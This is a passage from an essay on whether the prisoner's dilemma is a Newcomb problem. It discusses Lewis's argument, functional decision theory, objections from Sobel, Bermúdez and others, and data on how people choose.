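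An imperfect computer can also give you a reason to cooperate. If it gets 8% of your choices wrong, your reason is the same whether its power supply is faulty or its model of you is crude. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Leslie says that he himself would not.

Lewis would probably answer that the only difference that matters between the actor and the replica is that the actor responds to what you do. If you had pushed the other button, the actor would have seen you and probably followed, but another prisoner in a separate room would have done what he did anyway. To suppose otherwise is to backtrack. This answer is harder to defend in the mirror universe. If the symmetry there is a law of nature, a world in which you throw a stone and your double doesn't would break that law, and it is no longer obvious what to hold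 fixed.

Leslie says that your behaviour can quasi-cause your identical twin's behaviour when the same genes produce both, but can't quasi-cause your twin to have those genes. It is hard to see how you could ensure the behaviour that the genes produce without also ensuring that your twin has them.

### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) start from Lewis's payoffs to make a more recent argument for cooperation. They use the payoffs in a "psychological twin" dilemma, in which the players choose in separate rooms but know that they reason alike. They credit Lewis with showing that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

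A functional decision theorist treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Her twin computes the same function. If the output is "cooperate", both get a million, and if it is "defect", both get a thousand, so she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares treat Newcomb's problem the same way. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, both must show 7336 for 6288 + 1048.

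They call this link "subjunctive dependence" and distinguish it from mere correlation. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential theorists are usually thought to abstain, but a functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion isn't computing her decision. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the difference using causal diagrams. Your twin's policy is not downstream of yours in a diagram of physical causes, so functional decision theory needs a diagram of logical consequences, in which it is.

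Functional decision theorists accept less of Lewis's reduction than they may appear to. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and avoiding death from cancer at $1,000,000, and a lesion associated with smoking is a potentially predictive process in Lewis's sense. Lewis would therefore treat the smoker much as he treats Newcomb's chooser. Yudkowsky and Soares would smoke but would leave the thousand in Newcomb's problem, so the kind of predictive process matters to them.

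They also reject the reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, because the dispute is about whether one-boxing is irrational. They add that the predictor responds only to the choice she foresees, not to how the agent reaches it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, gives an answer in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) close to the one Lewis would probably have given. He answers that you are choosing only your own move. A causal theorist asks what would happen if *you* chose differently, while a functional decision theorist asks what would happen if the theory recommended something different, which would change what every follower of the theory does, including your twin.

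Schwarz also doubts that the functional question has a clear answer. A function that outputs "defect" could not have output "cooperate", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have had a different sum, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, but they regard the difficulty as technical and note that mathematicians reason about unproved claims all the time.

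Schwarz thinks a simpler way to get prisoners to cooperate is for them to care about each other. In Lewis's game, they would only need to care a little. Leaving the thousand costs you $1,000 and causes your partner to receive $1,000,000. So if you value his money at more than a thousandth of your own, you should leave the thousand according to causal decision theory, whether or not he is anything like you.

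## Are the two problems the same? Objections, replies and what people choose

An evidential theorist can reject Lewis's advice to defect and still agree that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. But several philosophers deny that the puzzles are the same. Most of their objections concern the end of Lewis's reduction, where a fellow prisoner replaces the predictor.

### When your partner's choice tells you nothing

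In 1985 the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argued that some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems and some are not. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, sets out Sobel's argument about players who are nearly certain of what will happen. In such a Newcomb problem, you are nearly certain that the predictor foresaw two-boxing if you two-box, and nearly certain that he foresaw one-boxing if you one-box. In the matching prisoner's dilemma, Sobel requires only that you be nearly certain that you and your partner will make the same move.

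You can have the second kind of certainty without the first. Recall the partner in Lewis's game who defects 99% of the time regardless, perhaps because he confesses whenever the police question him. If you are also 99% sure that you will defect, because you know your own character, the chance that you match is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98%. But if you did cooperate, the chance of his cooperating too would still be only 1%, so evidential and causal decision theory both tell you to defect. (The figures are only an illustration, but Sobel's own example has the same pattern.)

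Sobel's example challenges the assumption that a fellow prisoner can serve as your replica. Badici accepts that such dilemmas exist but doesn't think they refute Lewis. A replica reasons as you do, but people who reason quite differently can make the same choice. Lewis had also said that a case could count as a version of Newcomb's problem even if the two ways of reasoning agree about it.

That last defence seems too generous. Lewis's general condition requires a process whose outcome could warrant a prediction that you will leave your thousand. Even if the habitual confessor left his, you would still be 99% likely to take yours. Badici says that even a poor replica warrants a poor prediction, but this partner isn't a replica. Sobel therefore seems right that not every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Lewis can still say that a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem whenever your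 partner's choice is evidence about yours.

Even then, the evidence may be too weak to make the two ways of reasoning clash. In Badici's example, the opaque box holds $1,100 instead of a million, and the other box still holds $1,000. Two people facing these payoffs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, but by Lewis's formula the two ways of reasoning would clash only if the pair's average estimated reliability exceeded (1 + 1000/1100)/2, or about 95.45%. Few pairs of people are that alike. Badici replies that one can easily adjust the payoffs to produce a clash. An experimenter can, but people in a prisoner's dilemma usually can't choose their payoffs. So even if prisoner's dilemmas are common, as Lewis remarked, clashes between the two decision theories may not be.

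### Bermúdez on what the players must believe

José Luis Bermúdez went further than Sobel in 2013. He argued that a player's beliefs can put him in a Newcomb problem or in a prisoner's dilemma, but never in both. In Badici's reconstruction, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. In Newcomb's problem, you are highly confident that you will get the million if and only if the predictive process indicates that you will leave the thousand.
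2. In Lewis's prisoner's dilemma, the rules tell you only that you will get the million if and only if your partner leaves his thousand.
3. To be in a Newcomb problem as well, you must be highly confident that your partner will leave his thousand if and only if the predictive process indicates that you will leave yours. In other words, you must be confident that the two of you are reliable replicas.
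4. If you are that confident, you can't take seriously the two outcomes in which you and your partner choose differently.
5. In a genuine prisoner's dilemma, you must take all four outcomes seriously.

Badici rejects the third premise because it treats the predictive process as separate from your partner's choice, so that you need a further belief to connect them. In Lewis's argument, your partner's choice *is* the predictive process. Lewis's condition is that the outcome of some process decides whether you get the million, and anyone who knows the rules of the dilemma knows that.

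The reliability of the process is a separate question, and Lewis's argument needs very little of it. If you are 60% confident that the two choices will match, whichever move you make, you give the two mismatched outcomes a combined 40% chance. That is too high to ignore, yet with Lewis's payoffs, evidential and causal reasoning still conflict.

A referee asked Badici whether a prisoner must also know that his partner's choice predicts his own. Badici answered that the players need only know that they are both rational and in symmetrical circumstances. This helps with the usual textbook cases, but not with Sobel's habitual confessor, whose partner has better evidence.

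Badici's reply works well for imperfect replicas but doesn't cover near-perfect twins, who may be unable to take a mismatch seriously. In their case the fifth premise looks doubtful. Badici mentions that one could question it but doesn't pursue the point. Game theorists usually assume that players are rational and know this about each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If defecting is the rational move, such players know that they will both defect, and they can dismiss the other three outcomes. By Bermúdez's standard, the textbook prisoner's dilemma would then not be a genuine one. The dominance argument requires only that you would get the mismatched payoff if your partner kept to his move and you changed yours, even if you think a mismatch unlikely.

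Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also defended Lewis and called Bermúdez's argument unsound. Mark Thomas Walker objected that Bermúdez assumed the prisoner's dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem. Without that assumption, it isn't clear why losing two outcomes should matter. A reliable predictor also makes two of the four outcomes in Newcomb's problem very unlikely, yet people still find that problem puzzling.

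### Is the predictor a player?

In 2015 Bermúdez took up Walker's challenge by distinguishing two kinds of choice. In a parametric choice, only your own act varies and the environment fixes everything else. In a strategic choice there are at least two players, and what is rational for each depends partly on what the others will do, which depends in turn on what is rational for them. Bermúdez held that Newcomb's problem is parametric and the prisoner's dilemma strategic. If so, Lewis can't replace the predictor with a prisoner without changing the kind of problem.

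Bermúdez gave three reasons for not counting the predictor as a player, and Badici answers each:

- *The predictor practically knows what you will do, whereas players choose without knowing each other's moves.* Badici answers that being reliable isn't the same as knowing, and that Lewis doesn't even need the predictor to be very reliable.
- *The predictor doesn't really choose, because what you do directly determines what he does.* Badici answers that he could have predicted otherwise, and that your choice doesn't cause his prediction.
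- *The predictor doesn't act on any preferences among the outcomes.* Badici answers that he wants to be right, so he prefers the two outcomes in which his prediction is true.

Walker (2015), in *Rejoinder to Bermúdez on Lewis, Newcomb's Problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, likewise denied that the distinction could support Bermúdez's conclusion.

Badici's last answer makes the predictor a player, but one without a prisoner's preferences. A predictor who only wants to be right is just as happy to predict one-boxing correctly as two-boxing. Woodward (2006) had already pointed this out in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, writing that, as far as one can tell, the predictor doesn't mind whether the chooser gets a million or a thousand, as long as the chooser gets something but not everything. A prisoner, by contrast, much prefers joint cooperation to joint defection.

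Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argued that in some versions of Newcomb's problem the chooser and the predictor are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. In those versions, two-boxing and a prediction of two-boxing form an equilibrium, but both parties would prefer one-boxing and a prediction of one-boxing.

Imagine, for example, a predictor who has to pay the million himself but would value seeing the chooser leave the thousand at $1,500,000. His gains and losses are:

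| | Chooser takes one box | Chooser takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor fills the box** | +$500,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| **Predictor leaves it empty** | +$1,500,000 | $0 |

The predictor saves a million by leaving the box empty, whatever the chooser does, yet he would rather fill it for a one-boxer than leave it empty for a two-boxer. Both players' payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. But the predictor now has a motive to leave the box empty even when he foresees one-boxing, much like the follower in Brams's model.

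None of this refutes Lewis, who claimed that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem, not that the predictor faces a prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner needs to know only his own payoffs to see that defecting is dominant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. He doesn't need to know what his partner wants, or even whether his partner is rational. His partner's motives matter more to the evidential argument for cooperating, because the prisoner has no track record like the predictor's from which to estimate the chance that they will choose alike.

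Susan Hurley argued in 1991 that the partner's motives matter in another way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she pointed out that each prisoner knows that the other is rational and how the other ranks the outcomes. This allows them to act jointly, since each can ask what the two of them should do and then do his part. In the original Newcomb problem, the chooser has nobody to do this with. Sobel thought that cooperative reasoning of this kind might be possible in the versions where the predictor has a stake in the outcome.

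Hurley's difference is real, but a prisoner's dilemma doesn't require the knowledge she describes, since two prisoners can be in one without knowing anything about each other's preferences. A two-boxer can also repeat his answer to Davis, that a prisoner controls only his own move. Hurley's argument is a stronger objection to Lewis's claim that one-boxing and cooperating with a like-minded partner express "one opinion in two guises". Someone may cooperate because he thinks of himself and his partner as a team, which gives him no reason to one-box.

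Philip Pettit also saw a difference between the two puzzles, but he still counted the prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem. He gave his conclusion in the title of his 1988 paper, *The prisoner's dilemma is an unexploitable Newcomb problem*.

### Playing more than once

Woodward's main complaint was that real-life prisoner's dilemmas are rarely played only once. He took examples from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, such as countries deciding whether to put up trade barriers, legislators deciding whether to support each other's bills, and a company setting prices against a single competitor. These players usually meet again, often without knowing how many more times.

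Collins noted that repetition can give you an ordinary causal reason to cooperate. Suppose you play Lewis's game twice, and your partner will leave his thousand in the second round only if you left yours in the first. Leaving yours in the first round costs you $1,000 and gets you $1,000,000 in the second. A causal theorist will leave it, because Lewis's requirement of causal independence no longer holds across the two rounds.

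Woodward also argued that in a repeated Newcomb's problem, a player who always leaves the thousand will do better than one who always takes it, even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Woodward is right about the totals, but they don't show that a causal theorist should leave the thousand. If earlier choices have no influence on later predictions, taking the thousand still adds $1,000 in every round. In that case, Woodward's argument is the old one that one-boxers end up richer, applied to many rounds.

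Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, used repetition to explain why both answers to Newcomb's problem seem attractive. He accepted that Lewis had shown how to model the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, and concluded that one should take both boxes if it happens once and one box if it repeats indefinitely. Nozick's story doesn't make clear whether the problem is repeated, since the predictor has a long record of predicting people's choices, including your own. Woodward took the same record to show that Newcomb's problem is the last round of a series, where your choice can't influence later rounds and taking the extra thousand is especially tempting.

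Lewis can reply that his prisoners play only once, as Woodward grants, so repeated play does not undermine his argument that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. It does weaken his use of everyday prisoner's dilemmas as real-life Newcomb problems, because people in everyday dilemmas can often influence what their partners do next.

### What people choose

Most of the available figures on what people choose concern Newcomb's problem. Nozick reported in 1969 that his friends and students "seem to divide almost evenly", as quoted in an obituary essay in Slate. Martin Gardner presented the problem in his *Scientific American* column in July 1973 and asked Nozick to look over readers' letters. Gardner's follow-up column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), printed Nozick's count of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox. Of these readers, 89 favoured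 one box and 37 favoured both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, 5 recommended some form of cheating, and 4 said that no such predictor could exist.

Philosophers lean the other way. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of the profession, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one. Neither group came close to agreement. The magazine's readers had chosen to write in, so their letters are a poor guide to what the public thinks.

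The letters also show that a person's choice reveals little about his reasons. Isaac Asimov would have taken both boxes to express his preference for free will, even if it cost him the million, a reason unrelated to dominance. Some readers said their choice depended on when the predictor acted. If he predicted after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that he would notice, and a few hoped to switch to both at the last minute. These readers wanted to influence the prediction, which a causal theorist would also want to do if he could. Many other one-boxers calculated that a reliability of 0.5005 was enough and saw no puzzle.

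People may also one-box because they are unsure which decision theory is correct. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post about a poll on the rationality forum Less Wrong, raised the possibility that people there were allowing for this uncertainty. One-boxers get a million and two-boxers a thousand, so even someone who thinks the case for two boxes is probably right might take one box to be safe.

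A predictor who always guessed "one box" would have been right about more than 70% of the *Scientific American* readers who picked a side, as the essay in Slate notes. But he would be right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so his average reliability by Lewis's measure is exactly one half. The million would be in the box whatever you chose, so under both decision theories you should take both boxes.

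Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma have found reasoning closer to the kind that interested Lewis. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Shafir and Tversky found that many people defect if they know that the other player has defected or if they know that he has cooperated, but cooperate if they don't know which he has done. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would make the same choice whichever of two things you learned, you should also make it when you don't know which is true. Shafir and Tversky thought that these people had failed to consider each possibility properly, and they explained choices in Newcomb's problem the same way.

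An evidential theorist can interpret the result more charitably. While you don't know your partner's move, your own cooperation may be evidence that he will cooperate. Once you know his move, your choice is no longer evidence about it, so you may as well defect. Someone who reasons like this has considered both possibilities and thinks that the sure-thing principle doesn't apply when an act is evidence about the state of the world. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to ask people how likely they think their partner is to make the same move as they do, both if they cooperate and if they defect. Even if everyone reasoned evidentially, a causal theorist could say that they were all making the same mistake.

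Other researchers have had real twins play the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, which cites work by Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger, identical and fraternal twins are more likely to cooperate than strangers, but nothing suggests they do so because of the argument about replicas. Twins generally care about each other and expect to go on seeing each other, and either reason would be enough to make them cooperate. A better test would be to have strangers play, tell some of them that their partners had made the same choices as they had in earlier problems, and see whether this made them more cooperative.

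A direct test of Lewis's "one opinion" would give both puzzles to the same people, with the same payoffs and equal confidence in the predictor and the partner. If the confidence differed, someone could one-box and defect without being inconsistent, because he trusts the predictor's record more than his partner's likeness to him. With equal confidence, a person who two-boxes but cooperates may care about his partner or, as Hurley suggested, think of the two of them as a team. A person who one-boxes but defects may think, as Nozick once suggested, that it matters whether somebody has acted on a belief about his choice. Or he may not have noticed that the two problems are alike, in which case his answers would be inconsistent but would not count against Lewis's reduction.
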